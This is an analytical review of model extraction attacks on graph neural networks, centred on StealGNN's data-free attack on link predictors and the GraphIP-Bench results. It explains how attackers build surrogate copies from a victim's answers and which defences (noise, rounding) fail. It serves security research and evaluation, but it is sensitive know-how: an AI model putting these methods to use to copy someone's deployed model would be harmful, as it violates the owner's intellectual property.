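The paper's headline figure of 84–89% agreement applies only to the first row, where the attacker holds about a quarter of the nodes. Filling in the neighbours' features contributed little to that figure, raising fidelity on Cora from 86.9% to 89.6%. The last four rows aren't directly comparable with the first three because their victim models were trained on only part of each graph.

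The attacker who has only a shadow graph never queries the victim. They train an ordinary model on the shadow graph and its labels, and this model still matches 71–82% of the victim's answers. As with easy pairs, 80% fidelity on nodes is therefore weak evidence of copying unless a model trained without queries does much worse.

Also in 2022, *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, by Shen, He and colleagues, studied victims that accept graphs they did not see in training. The victim trains on 20% of the dataset's nodes, and the attacker queries it with a graph made from a different 30%. For each node, the victim returns the probability of every category, the node's embedding, or a two-dimensional projection of the embedding, of the kind used to draw a graph on a screen.

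The attacker trains a GNN to reproduce the numbers the target model returns, then freezes it and trains a small classifier on top. An attacker who has the nodes' features but no edges first links each node to the most similar nodes and refines those links with a learning algorithm called IDGL. There are six attacks, because the target can return three types of answer and the attacker may or may not have the edges.

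With GraphSAGE as the surrogate, fidelity on Pubmed was 90–92% when the victim returned probabilities, 91–94% when it returned embeddings and 73–89% when it returned projections, depending on the victim's architecture. Fidelity was about the same for attackers who had no edges. Query graphs with only 3% of the dataset's nodes gave similar results in most cases.

Some of this did not come from the victim, because Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the true categories of the query nodes and trains the final classifier on them. In their comparison on Pubmed, their attack reached 90–92% fidelity, while Wu and colleagues' attack, which makes no queries, reached 82%. Querying seems to add roughly 8 to 11 points, although the two experiments used different victims and divided the data differently.

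### Fewer queries and less context

*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) considered an attacker who has plenty of unlabelled data like the victim's but can make only 100 queries, or ten in some tests. This attacker gets an encoder without querying the victim. If the victim is inductive, a GCN with random, untrained weights is enough, because message passing mixes each node's features with its neighbours' regardless of the weights. If the victim is transductive, the attacker trains an encoder on their own graph with a self-supervised method, which needs no labels.

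The attacker then groups the nodes' embeddings into clusters, one for each available query, and queries the node nearest each cluster's centre. They train a small classifier on the categories the target model returns.

With 100 queries to GraphSAGE victims, fidelity ranged from 74% on a network of Wikipedia articles to 93% on a network of physicists who have written papers together. On a graph of posts from the discussion site Reddit, training an entire GNN on 100 randomly chosen answers gave 47% fidelity. Using the untrained encoder instead raised this to 77%, and choosing the queries by cluster raised it to 83%. The largest gain therefore came from the encoder, which used no information from the victim. On the physics network, however, training the entire GNN on random answers already gave 91%.

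Ten queries were not enough to make a good copy of a transductive victim. On Cora, one surrogate classified 58% of papers correctly, compared with 83% for the victim.

Song, Jia and Palanisamy (2026), in *Dagger*, argue that earlier experiments gave the attacker too much information. They examined the published code for those experiments and found that, except in a few inductive attacks, it runs the victim model on the full graph and only limits which outputs the attacker sees. Those outputs reflect neighbours that the attacker could not have submitted.

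The attacker in these experiments holds the subgraph induced by 5% of the nodes, meaning those nodes and only the edges among them. The victim model receives only this subgraph and returns only a category for each node. On a sparse graph, many of these nodes are left with no neighbours, and the victim's predictions become less accurate and less evenly spread across the categories. On Cora, one victim returned its most common category 45 times as often as its rarest, and another never returned one of the seven categories.

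Dagger's surrogate is designed for these conditions. It computes a vector from each node's own features, so that even isolated nodes get a useful one, then spreads the vectors along the available edges. During training, it also blends the vectors of nodes from different categories to create intermediate examples. The attacker then freezes the encoder and retrains the last layer. This step repeats examples of rare categories until all categories are equally common, and corrects the scores for the original imbalance.

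Dagger reached 74–76% fidelity against four victim architectures on Cora with 135 queries. Song and colleagues reran the strongest of Wu and colleagues' attacks with the same 5% of nodes. It reached 57–67% fidelity with 686 queries, down from the 90% that Wu and colleagues had reported. The original attacker held 25% of the nodes, which must explain some of the drop, so the comparison doesn't show how much the full graph had helped.

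The attacks produced better copies on easier graphs, even when the victim model was protected. Song and colleagues tested one defence that looks for unusual queries and another that plants a watermark. On Pubmed and the physics network, copies of victim models with either defence still reached 92–98% fidelity.

Song and colleagues also measured fidelity on borderline nodes, where the victim's two highest probabilities are less than 0.2 apart. On Cora, Dagger's copies agreed with the victim on only 33–42% of these nodes. This is a problem for an attacker who wants to rehearse an attack on the copy, because borderline nodes are the most likely to move into another category after a small change.

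### Why researchers chose node classifiers

The papers give little explanation for choosing node classification. Wu and colleagues call it a typical task for GNNs. DeFazio and Ramesh list link prediction as future work. Shen and colleagues call the restriction to node-level answers a limitation and expect that models that classify whole graphs would need a different approach.

Later studies attacked GNNs that perform other tasks. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) adapts the methods of Wu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues to models that assign one label to an entire graph. Zhuang and colleagues tested their data-free attack on link prediction in 2024. But *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) still describes earlier work on GNN extraction as focused on node-level tasks and modest models, each trained on a single graph. It targets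 large pretrained models that can handle several tasks, so an attacker who copied one could also use it for link prediction.

The rest of the explanation is inference. A node classifier gives one label per input, as an image classifier does, and methods for extracting image classifiers already existed. Wu and colleagues took their two measures, accuracy and fidelity, from attacks on ordinary neural networks, and both apply to nodes unchanged. Budgets are also simple to state for a node classifier, such as "a quarter of the nodes" or "100 queries", whereas a query to a link predictor might cover one pair of nodes or thousands.

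The standard datasets also helped make node classifiers the first target. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed have a category for every paper, and each of the five experiments used at least one of them. The datasets can't be the whole reason, though, because the same graphs also work for link prediction, as in Kipf and Welling's tests on Cora.

Another likely reason is that security researchers interested in edges worked on link stealing instead. The 2025 survey of extraction attacks by Zhao and colleagues divides attacks on graph models into link stealing, structure inference, node feature extraction and attacks on inductive models. The first three recover data about the graph. The survey covers copying a model mainly under the fourth, where it discusses how to choose queries when their number is tightly limited, and in a separate passage on data-free extraction. Its section on graph models mentions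 no attack that copies a link predictor.

The usual experiment is also hard to adapt to link predictors. When the victim is a node classifier, the experimenter can give the attacker all of a graph's features and edges and still keep the labels secret. For a link predictor, the edges are the labels, so an attacker who has the victim's whole graph can train a link predictor on it just as the owner did, without making any queries. The experimenter must decide which edges to withhold, and the difficulty of the attack depends on that choice.

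### Which methods carry over to pairs

Training a surrogate on recorded answers carries over to link predictors with little change. Matching embeddings, as Shen and colleagues do, could be more effective against some link predictors than against node classifiers. An attacker who has copied a node classifier's embeddings must still train a classifier on top of them. Kipf and Welling's dot-product decoder has no weights, so anyone who copies the encoder has the complete link predictor. If the decoder is a neural network, the attacker also needs answers about pairs of nodes to train a substitute. SEAL has no fixed node embeddings to match. Embedding matching also assumes that the service returns embeddings, which favors the attacker.

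Reconstructing a missing graph is a different problem when the victim predicts links, because guessing edges from features is itself link prediction. An attacker who can do it well already has much of what they want to steal. If the guesses are poor, the victim computes its answers from a misleading graph. The quality of the guesses can matter a lot even for node classification. When Shen and colleagues attacked a GAT that returned embeddings on Citeseer, their copy was 88% accurate with edges supplied by IDGL, 74% with edges between similar nodes, and 41% with random edges. With a link predictor, a guessed edge may also join the pair the attacker is asking about and so raise its score.

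The query-free encoder of Podhajski and colleagues also has a counterpart in link prediction. Ma and colleagues showed that a simple encoder with a dot product can amount to counting common neighbours, so an attacker who holds most of the graph can have a passable link predictor before making any queries.

Budgets counted in nodes do not transfer to link prediction. Dagger's budget of 5% of Cora is 135 nodes, which form 9,045 pairs. If the attacker gets the nodes at random, only about 13 of these pairs are edges. Most of the 135 nodes have no neighbours in the sample, so the victim model receives almost no graph structure.

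Choosing queries by cluster works for node classifiers because nodes with similar embeddings tend to belong to the same category, so one query per cluster covers most categories. Against a link predictor, it could make the attack worse. The chosen nodes are unlike each other by design, so pairs made from them would mostly be obvious non-edges. The attacker would have to cluster or rank pairs instead of nodes.

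Dagger's rebalancing is easier to adapt, since the attacker can repeat the few "edge" answers in training until they are as common as the "no edge" answers. But repetition adds no information, and a surrogate trained repeatedly on the same 13 edges may memorise them.

A link predictor's answers also contain less information than a node classifier's. A classifier with seven categories returns seven probabilities, six of which can vary independently because all seven must add up to 1. These show the attacker which other categories were likely according to the victim model. A link predictor returns a single score for each pair of nodes. If the service gives only labels, one of seven categories carries up to 2.8 bits of information, while a yes or no carries at most one. The attacker can make up for this with more queries, but only if the service allows them.

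Song and colleagues' test on borderline nodes works for pairs of nodes too. A link predictor has only two possible outcomes, so a gap of less than 0.2 between their probabilities means a score between 0.4 and 0.6. Fidelity on those pairs would show how closely a copy follows the victim near the boundary between "no edge" and "edge", which a test full of easy negatives barely measures.

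## The data-free attack tested on link prediction

An attacker who holds a link predictor's training graph can train a rival model without querying the predictor, so the rival's performance may not show whether the predictor can be copied from its answers. A data-free attack avoids this problem because the attacker starts with no graph. The attacker generates graphs, submits them to the victim and trains a surrogate on the answers. Zhuang and colleagues built such an attack, StealGNN, and tested it on node classifiers and nine link predictors, which makes it an early direct test of copying a link predictor from its answers.

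Most earlier data-free attacks targeted image models. These attacks train an extra network, the generator, to produce the queries. *Data-Free Adversarial Knowledge Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), by some of the same researchers, had already applied this approach to GNNs, but for knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another and has access to the internals of both. The StealGNN attacker sees only the victim's hard-label outputs.

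The attack works only if the victim model accepts graphs that a customer supplies, so it can't be used on a service that takes only two node identifiers. The attacker must also know how many features the victim model takes for each node, which Zhuang and colleagues assume is in the service's specifications.

### Inventing a graph

The generator turns a vector of random numbers into a table of node features, with one row per node and one column per feature. Every entry lies between −1 and 1. The experiments used 250 nodes per graph, so the table for a generated graph in Cora's format has 250 rows and 1,433 columns, or 358,250 entries.

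Zhuang and colleagues compared three ways of adding edges. The simplest gives each node only a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself. Message passing then has no neighbours to combine, so the encoder computes each embedding from that node's features alone.

Another method joins nodes with similar features, measured by the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors:

cosine(u, v) = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

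Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and perpendicular vectors have a cosine of 0. The generator adds an edge wherever the cosine exceeds a threshold, which was 0.1 in the experiments.

The most elaborate method, full parameterisation, ignores the features and gives every pair of nodes its own adjustable edge weight. It forces the weights to be symmetric and non-negative, and scales them down for nodes with many connections. To tune the weights, it blanks out some of the invented feature values and trains a separate GCN to restore them by message passing. The method assumes that weights that help with this task will form a more meaningful graph. The resulting edges have fractional weights, so the victim would have to accept weighted edges.

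### Training the generator against the surrogate

The surrogate learns by minimising cross-entropy, the usual loss for link predictors, with the victim's labels in place of true ones. If the victim labels a pair of nodes "edge", a surrogate probability of 0.7 for that edge adds −log(0.7), or 0.36, to the loss, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30.

The generator has the opposite aim. A graph on which the two models already agree teaches the surrogate little, so the generator changes its graphs to increase the disagreement, and the surrogate then adjusts to reduce it. With *z* for the random vector, *G* for the generator, *V* for the victim, *S* for the surrogate and *D* for the disagreement, the whole attack is a two-player game:

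min over S, max over G, of the average of D( V(G(z)), S(G(z)) )

Each round consists of two updates to the generator and then five to the surrogate. The attack runs for 100 rounds.

### How the generator finds harder graphs

To increase the disagreement, the attacker needs its gradient, which shows how a small change to each number in the graph would affect the disagreement. Calculating the gradient exactly requires the weights of both models, but the attacker has only the surrogate's. StealGNN has three versions, which handle the missing weights differently.

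One version estimates the gradient with extra queries. The attacker shifts the graph's values by a small amount ε in a random direction *u*, queries the victim again and records the change in the generator's loss *L*:

gradient ≈ d × [ L(graph + εu) − L(graph) ] / ε × u

Here *d* is the number of values in the graph. The attacker does this for two random directions and averages the results. Zhuang and colleagues found that two directions were accurate enough, although two is very few for a graph with 358,250 feature values.

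Hard labels make the estimate worse. A tiny shift rarely flips an answer from "no edge" to "edge", so the victim's contribution to the loss usually doesn't change. Zhuang and colleagues first soften the labels, replacing a 1 with a slightly smaller number, but if the answer hasn't flipped, the softened label is the same too. Most of the extra queries therefore measure only how the surrogate's output changed, which the attacker could have calculated without querying the victim.

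The one-surrogate version makes that calculation directly. It treats the victim's labels as fixed and computes the gradient through the surrogate alone, assuming that the surrogate increasingly resembles the victim during training.

The two-surrogate version trains two copies at once, and the generator is trained to produce graphs on which their outputs differ. The generator's loss is the negative of the standard deviation between the two copies' outputs, averaged over all the answers. If one copy gives a pair a score of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3, the victim's score must differ from at least one of them, and that copy can learn from the error. The finished surrogate averages the outputs of both copies.

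### Results on nine victims

Zhuang and colleagues trained a GCN, a GAT and a GraphSAGE victim on each of three graphs: a trimmed version of Cora with 2,485 papers, the Pubmed citation network, and A-Computers, a network of 13,381 products with edges between products that customers buy together. For each victim, they tried one to five layers and 16 to 256 hidden units, and kept the design with the highest test accuracy. The default surrogate was a two-layer GCN with 256 hidden units.

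For comparison, they also queried each victim with its real training data and with random graphs from an untrained generator. The table shows these results next to those of the two-surrogate attack with fully parameterised graphs. It gives two accuracies for each victim because the paper's results and its appendix disagree. The first is each surrogate's accuracy plus its printed gap from the victim, and the second is the figure in the appendix.

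| Victim | Graph | Victim accuracy, from results | Victim accuracy, from appendix | Random graphs | Real data | Two-surrogate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Cora | 89.68% | 89.70% | 80.12% | 89.59% | 90.65% |
| GCN | Pubmed | 88.10% | 88.10% | 72.85% | 87.72% | 88.12% |
| GCN | A-Computers | 93.84% | 93.84% | 80.68% | 90.70% | 87.48% |
| GAT | Cora | 89.68% | 84.24% | 75.32% | 89.30% | 89.45% |
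| GAT | Pubmed | 70.37% | 63.04% | 50.21% | 65.70% | 66.25% |
| GAT | A-Computers | 82.75% | 81.84% | 66.79% | 84.64% | 80.02% |
| GraphSAGE | Cora | 92.47% | 92.47% | 77.25% | 91.15% | 90.59% |
| GraphSAGE | Pubmed | 86.84% | 86.91% | 75.60% | 87.90% | 87.43% |
| GraphSAGE | A-Computers | 86.30% | 86.42% | 71.10% | 90.38% | 84.78% |

Against the GCN victim on Cora, the attack produced a surrogate that was slightly more accurate than the victim and more than ten points better than one trained on random graphs. Across all nine victims, the attack's surrogates scored 7 to 16 points higher than those trained on random graphs. On Cora and Pubmed, they scored within 1.1 points of surrogates trained by querying the victim with real data.

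The attack did worse on A-Computers, scoring 3 to 6 points lower than with real data and 6.4 points below the GCN victim. One possible reason is that the graph is denser. A product in A-Computers has about 37 neighbours on average, compared with four for a paper in Cora, so sparse invented graphs may be a poor substitute for the real one.

The choice of version made little difference. Averaged over the nine victims and the three kinds of edges, accuracy was 83.8% with estimated gradients, 84.0% with one surrogate and 84.8% with two. The gain from the second surrogate may come from averaging two models, which often improves accuracy by itself, rather than from better queries. Zhuang and colleagues don't report how either model from the two-surrogate attack performed alone.

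### Edges that hardly matter

Zhuang and colleagues call full parameterisation the most effective way to add edges, which they attribute to the variety of graphs it can produce. For link prediction, however, average accuracy was 84.3% with full parameterisation and 84.1% with either of the other two methods. An attacker could therefore leave out edges between different nodes with almost no loss of accuracy.

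This makes sense for a GCN, which combines neighbours by a fixed formula. A surrogate that learns the GCN's weights from isolated nodes can apply the same formula when it later runs on a real graph. GAT and GraphSAGE learn part of how they combine neighbours, which is harder to copy from isolated nodes, but self-loops worked about as well against them too.

Zhuang and colleagues also report that accuracy drops significantly when the cosine threshold goes above 0.11, which they attribute to the graphs having almost no edges. But every node has a cosine of 1 with itself, so a graph that loses all its other edges is identical to the self-loop graph, which performed well on Cora. Something else must have caused at least part of the drop.

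### How much came from the victim

Although the attacker has no real data, the surrogate is tested on real data. It needs the papers' features, and presumably the remaining citations, to predict Cora's hidden citations. Message passing over a real graph is useful even without training, so part of the surrogate's accuracy may come from the test graph rather than from what the attacker stole.

The evaluation lacks a baseline surrogate that never queries the victim, such as a GCN with random weights, to measure how much of the attack's 90.65% on Cora comes from the victim's answers. The surrogate trained on random graphs can't serve as this baseline because it also learns from those answers. If the baseline scored 60%, the victim's answers would account for about 30 points, compared with fewer than six if it scored 85%.

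The Cora results give some reason to doubt that the surrogates were simply imitating their victims. According to the appendix, the three victims had accuracies of 84.24%, 89.70% and 92.47%, a spread of eight points, while the three surrogates were all between 89.45% and 90.65%. If the appendix is right, the copy of the GAT was five points more accurate than the GAT itself. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that surrogates sometimes beat their victims because invented data are cleaner than real data. A larger surrogate could have the same effect, since the GAT victim had a single layer with 16 hidden units.

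Pubmed provides much better evidence of copying, because the GAT victim's surrogate reproduced its weakness. The GAT victim reached only 63% or 70% there, and its surrogate reached 66.25%, while the GCN victim's surrogate reached 88.12% on the same graph. Both surrogates used the same default design, so the 22-point difference must come mainly from the victims' outputs.

The generator's learning rate of 0.000001, used with the Adam optimiser, is also puzzling. Adam normally changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so 200 updates would move a weight by only about 0.0002. That is a very small change to produce a gain of 7 to 16 points over an untrained generator. The printed rate may be a mistake, or the random graphs may have differed from the attack's graphs in other ways, such as their edges.

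### Accuracy without fidelity

Zhuang and colleagues report both accuracy and fidelity for node classifiers, but only accuracy for link predictors. On Cora, the GCN victim was right on 89.68% of test pairs and the two-surrogate copy on 90.65%. Those accuracies are consistent with fidelity anywhere from 80.3%, if the two models never made a mistake on the same pair, to 99.0%, if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible. If their mistakes were unrelated, fidelity would be 82.3%.

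The corresponding range for the surrogate trained on random graphs is 69.8% to 90.4%, which overlaps with the range for the full attack. The accuracies alone therefore aren't enough to show that the trained generator produced a more faithful copy.

The paper's node results show that surrogates with similar accuracy can differ in fidelity. On Pubmed, surrogates trained on real data had about 77% accuracy whether they copied a GAT or a GCN, but their fidelity was 90% for the GAT and 98% for the GCN. The link results are therefore weak evidence of how well a copy would serve for rehearsing an attack on the original.

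### Which pairs were in the test

The paper defines its surrogate loss as a sum over the victim model's outputs for nodes and doesn't give a version for pairs of nodes. It also doesn't describe the decoder, how many edges the researchers held out for testing, or how they sampled the non-edges.

The test sets probably had equal numbers of edges and non-edges, because a surrogate trained on random graphs had 50.21% accuracy against the GAT on Pubmed. That is about what a model would get on a balanced test by always giving the same answer. If the non-edges were random pairs, as is usual, most of them were easy to classify.

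The training queries must have included pairs without an edge, at least in the self-loop version, where no edge joins two different nodes. With the other kinds of graph, the attacker might also have queried pairs that the generator had just joined. Dong and colleagues' warning about the dual role of edges would then apply, because the victim's answer would partly reflect an edge the attacker had added.

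Zhuang and colleagues attacked node classifiers on a fourth graph, OGB-Arxiv, a citation network with 169,343 papers, but left it out of the link experiments because they ran out of memory. A full table of scores for that graph has 28.7 billion entries and takes up about 115 gigabytes at four bytes each, compared with 1.6 gigabytes for Pubmed. This is another clue that the researchers may have scored all pairs at once. Processing the pairs in batches would have avoided the problem, so the omission doesn't show that large link predictors are safe.

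The paper also doesn't explain what kept the surrogate from predicting "no edge" for every pair. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess how the attacker balanced the answers.

### Printed figures that do not add up

The results and the appendix disagree most about the accuracy of the GAT victim. On Cora, the results imply 89.68% and the appendix lists 84.24%. The GCN's implied accuracy on Cora is also exactly 89.68%, so the GAT's gaps may have been calculated from the wrong victim. On Pubmed, the results imply 70.37% for the GAT and the appendix lists 63.04%. The two-surrogate copy is four points worse than the victim if the results' figure is right, but three points better if the appendix's is.

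Some individual gaps are also wrong. The paper puts the two-surrogate attack 5.36 points below the GCN victim on A-Computers, but 93.84 minus 87.48 is 6.36. The gaps for the other two kinds of edges in that attack are also one point too small. For the GraphSAGE victims, the printed gaps for random graphs match the distance to one of the attacks, not to the victim. On Cora, the paper gives that gap as 10.54 points, but it should be 15.22.

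Whether a surrogate matches or beats its victim therefore depends on which figures one trusts, especially for the GAT. This does not reverse the comparison between trained and random graphs, which relies on the surrogates' own accuracies.

### What 100 queries means

Zhuang and colleagues set the query budget at 100, but one "query" in their algorithm is a full round of training. Each round has two generator updates and five surrogate updates, and most of these updates require output from the victim model.

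Each generator update takes three calls to the victim when the attacker estimates gradients, one for the original graph and two for the shifted ones. It takes one call in the one-surrogate version and none in the two-surrogate version, which compares only the attacker's own models. The surrogate's five updates take five calls if each uses a new graph, but only one if they all use the same graph. Either is possible because the algorithm doesn't show when the attacker draws new random numbers.

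| Version | Calls in 100 rounds, one graph for all five surrogate updates | Calls in 100 rounds, new graph for each | Pairs, if the victim scores all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated gradient | 700 | 1,100 | 21.8 to 34.2 million |
| One surrogate | 300 | 700 | 9.3 to 21.8 million |
| Two surrogates | 100 | 500 | 3.1 to 15.6 million |

Only the two-surrogate version could stay within 100 calls, and only by using one graph per round. Even that isn't certain, because the printed algorithm includes another generator update for this version, with no source given for its gradient. If that update uses the victim's labels, it adds up to 200 calls.

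The last column follows from the size of the graphs. A graph with 250 nodes has 31,125 pairs, so 100 graphs have 3.1 million, slightly more than the trimmed Cora graph. The GCN victim on Cora had one layer with 128 hidden units, or about 183,000 weights. An attacker who got an answer for every pair would have at least 17 answers for each weight. Many of the answers would be predictable, but that is still a lot of data. If the attacker asked about only a sample of pairs, the total would be lower, but the paper doesn't mention sampling.

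The gap is also large for node classifiers. An attacker who asks about one node at a time gets 100 categories from 100 queries, whereas StealGNN gets at least 25,000 from its 100 rounds. Podhajski and colleagues criticise existing GNN attacks for assuming no hard limit on queries. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge the need for query access as a limitation.

Whether a query limit stops the attack depends on what the service counts. If each request can contain a whole graph and return every pair, a limit of 100 requests per customer would allow the version of the attack that needs the fewest queries, while a limit of 100 pairs would stop it in the first round. Smaller graphs might help the attacker because they contain fewer pairs. In tests on Cora and Pubmed, Zhuang and colleagues still got satisfactory accuracy with 50-node graphs, which have only 1,225 pairs each, but they don't report a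 separate test of graph size for link prediction.

### Noise that preserves the label

Some owners add noise to the model's scores to hinder extraction, but too little to change the predicted label. Zhuang and colleagues argue that this can't stop StealGNN, because the attack never uses the scores. If a link predictor predicts an edge for any score above 0.5, the noise might change a score from 0.83 to 0.64, but the model would still predict an edge. By definition, then, the attacker gets the same training data and ends up with the same surrogate, so the argument needs no experiment.

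It covers only noise that leaves the labels unchanged, though. An owner can also add noise before applying the threshold and let some labels change. Zhuang and colleagues object that wrong labels would make the service worse for honest customers, but small noise changes only the labels of pairs that score near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a pair scores 0.52, and the owner adds a random number between −0.05 and 0.05. The label flips 30% of the time. If the scores are well calibrated, "edge" was right for only 52% of such pairs without noise, and the noise lowers the service's accuracy on them to 50.8%. The label of a pair that scores 0.9 never flips. The owner can therefore hide the exact position of the boundary with little loss of accuracy for customers who need yes/no answers.

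Noise could harm StealGNN more than it harms customers. StealGNN's generator searches for graphs on which models disagree, and many of those disagreements may lie close to the decision boundary, where flips are most common. But if the service draws new noise for every query, an attacker can ask about the same pair nine times and take the majority answer, which would reduce the error rate from 30% to about 10%. An owner can prevent this by always giving a repeated query the same noisy answer. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test any defence, and no one measured how noise affects link extraction until GraphIP-Bench in 2026.

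The owner may have a better defence than noise. StealGNN's invented features range from −1 to 1, but features that record the words in a paper can't be negative, so a service could simply reject queries that contain negative values. The attacker could then restrict the generator to valid values, though this might make the copy worse. Zhuang and colleagues recommend defences that react to suspicious queries, and differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one training record can affect a model's outputs.

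### Code and replications

Reading the original code would settle many of these questions, including the choice of pairs and the number of calls. The paper doesn't link to any code, and its conference page lists neither code nor a correction.

A different research group has written its own implementation of the attack for PyGIP, an open-source library of attacks and defences for GNNs, and it differs from the original in important ways. StealGNN's three versions differ in how they train the generator, and all of them use hard labels. In GraphIP-Bench, which relies on PyGIP, Zhao and colleagues define the three versions by how the surrogate learns. The first matches the victim's soft outputs, the second uses hard labels, and the third adds a term that encourages two surrogates to agree. The original two-surrogate attack instead rewards the generator for making the surrogates disagree.

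Zhao and colleagues compared the fidelity of their three versions with the published figures for node classifiers on Cora. They got 90.2%, 96.8% and 92.7%, against 73.7%, 92.8% and 93.0% in the original paper. The comparison is loose because the 73.7% belongs to the random-graph baseline, not to an attack, and because Zhao and colleagues describe the other two original figures as results on a real graph, although they come from invented graphs with only self-loops. They made no such comparison for link prediction, for which the original paper reports no fidelity figures. They also ran their three versions against a link predictor, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the original link experiment.

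## A shared benchmark: eleven attacks on one link predictor

In GraphIP-Bench, Zhao and colleagues ran eleven attacks on a single link predictor, with and without defences. They reported fidelity, whereas Zhuang and colleagues, who ran one attack on nine link predictors, reported accuracy. With no defence, nine of the eleven surrogates agreed with the victim on 92–98% of test pairs. Those figures are less impressive than they look, because a surrogate that never predicts an edge would apparently have scored about 71% on the same test.

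### The common protocol

Published attacks are hard to compare because each paper uses its own graphs, budgets and victim models. GraphIP-Bench, by Zhao and colleagues, runs twelve attacks under the same conditions. Every attacker sees only the victim's outputs. The benchmark divides each dataset into separate parts for training, validation, testing and querying, uses three random seeds, and doesn't tune the attacks individually. The default victim and surrogate are both GCNs with 16 hidden units. Most of the benchmark concerns node classification, including its tests of whether watermarks survive extraction.

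The link-prediction test uses Cora, with PyTorch Geometric's standard split and a budget setting of 0.25. Six attacks, MEA0 to MEA5, come from Wu and colleagues. The MEA0 attacker knows the features and connections of some nodes, the MEA1 attacker only features, and the MEA2 attacker only connections. MEA3, MEA4 and MEA5 use a shadow graph. AdvMEA, by DeFazio and Ramesh, starts from a small patch of the graph. CEGA chooses which nodes to query partly by how central they are. DFEA I, II and III are the benchmark's versions of StealGNN. The link test leaves out the twelfth attack, which trains an extra model to reconstruct missing edges.

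The defences change the victim's scores before the attacker sees them. Light noise adds a random number with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score, and heavy noise uses 0.20. Two-bit rounding rounds each score to one of four values. Gradient redirection alters the scores to mislead a surrogate during training. The table gives each surrogate's fidelity in percent.

| Attack | No defence | Light noise | Heavy noise | Two-bit rounding | Gradient redirection |
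|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEA0 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 94.2 | 84.9 | 70.9 |
| MEA1 | 94.8 | 93.7 | 92.8 | 87.2 | 71.9 |
| MEA2 | 95.6 | 92.8 | 90.4 | 28.9 | 94.3 |
| MEA3 | 73.1 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 70.4 |
| MEA4 | 85.3 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 28.9 | 79.2 |
| MEA5 | 93.8 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 81.9 | 71.1 |
| AdvMEA | 97.9 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 80.7 |
| CEGA | 92.1 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 71.0 |
| DFEA I | 94.4 | 94.4 | 89.9 | 28.9 | 92.6 |
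| DFEA II | 94.0 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 28.9 | 93.4 |
| DFEA III | 94.4 | 92.9 | 91.1 | 28.9 | 28.9 |

### What a constant answer would score

The number 28.9 appears six times in the table, across five attacks and two defences. Surrogates that had learned different things would be very unlikely to agree with the victim at exactly the same rate, so all six probably give the same answer for every pair. Zhao and colleagues say that 28.9% is the share of positive edges in the test split, which would mean that these surrogates always predict "edge". A surrogate that always predicts "no edge" would then score 71.1%.

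The fidelity of a surrogate that always answers "edge" is the share of pairs that the victim labels "edge", which may well differ here from the share of true edges. Under PyTorch Geometric's default settings, half the test pairs would be true edges. In that case, a victim that labels only 28.9% of pairs "edge" misses at least 42% of the true edges and is at most 78.9% accurate. If 28.9% is also the share of true edges, the test set contains about two and a half non-edges for each edge. Either way, the baseline for fidelity is 71.1%, provided the six surrogates do always answer "edge".

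Any fidelity above 71.1% has to come from correctly copied "edge" predictions. Each one the surrogate gets right adds to its score, and each "edge" prediction the victim doesn't share subtracts from it. The surrogate's share of the possible gain is

gain = (fidelity − 71.1) / (100 − 71.1)

On this scale, MEA0's 95.3% becomes 84%, AdvMEA's 97.9% becomes 93%, and the three data-free attacks score 79–81%. These surrogates learned to recognise many of the pairs that the victim predicts as edges. MEA4's 85.3% becomes about 50%, and MEA3's 73.1% becomes 7%. MEA3 therefore failed almost completely against an undefended victim, even though its surrogate agreed with the victim on 73% of pairs.

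### Why noise did little

Light noise lowered fidelity by at most 2.8 points, and heavy noise by at most 5.2. One would expect such small drops because the noise averages zero. If the victim's true score for a pair is 0.7, heavy noise pushes it below 0.5 about one time in six, but a surrogate trains on many pairs, and the errors on similar pairs largely cancel out.

DFEA II learns only from labels, so its results show the effect of noise strong enough to flip some of them. Its fidelity fell from 94.0% to 91.3% under heavy noise, which suggests that a few wrong labels are not enough to ruin a label-only attack.

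The losses are larger on the rescaled measure. Heavy noise lowered MEA5 from 79% of the possible gain to 63%, and DFEA I from 81% to 65%. The drop is noticeable but far from enough to prevent theft. Some of it may come from how the surrogates were scored. If Zhao and colleagues compared them with the victim's noisy answers, even a perfect copy would have lost points.

### What rounding may have broken

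Two-bit rounding lowered the fidelity of all eleven attacks and left five surrogates at 28.9%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rounding's success to the reduced information in each answer. But the fidelity of DFEA II, which uses only labels, fell from 94.0% to 28.9%, so the rounding must have changed some labels.

Rounding probably changed many of the labels, though whether it can depends on the four values the defence uses. With 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, a score of 0.45 becomes 0.33 and a score of 0.55 becomes 0.67, so both stay on the same side of a 0.5 threshold. With 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a score of 0.45 becomes 0.5, which a rule of "0.5 or more" would count as an edge. An attacker whose queries mostly scored just under 0.5 would then receive almost only "edge" labels. Invented graphs might be especially prone to this because they are unlike anything the victim model was trained on, so it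 may give many of their pairs middling scores. A mistake in how the experiment handled rounded scores could produce the same result.

The published link results give only label fidelity, which can't show whether rounding destroyed the surrogate's ranking of pairs or only moved its scores across the threshold. Suppose a surrogate scores every pair that the victim labels an edge at 0.9 and every other pair at 0.6. It labels everything "edge" and gets 28.9% fidelity, but its ranking is perfect, and raising the threshold to 0.75 would bring its fidelity to 100%. Another surrogate that scores every pair at 0.8 would also get 28.9%, but it doesn't rank the pairs at all. AUC measured against the victim's labels would distinguish the two.

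A drop to 28.9% overstates the protection, because an attacker could try the same repair. If they notice that their copy always predicts "edge", they can raise its threshold until it predicts edges at a plausible rate. If that fails, they can switch to always predicting "no edge" and get 71.1%.

Rounding weakened six of the attacks much less. CEGA still reached 87.8%, or 58% of the possible gain. An owner can't choose which attack a thief will use, so the most successful attack after rounding is a better guide to how well rounding protects the model than the average is.

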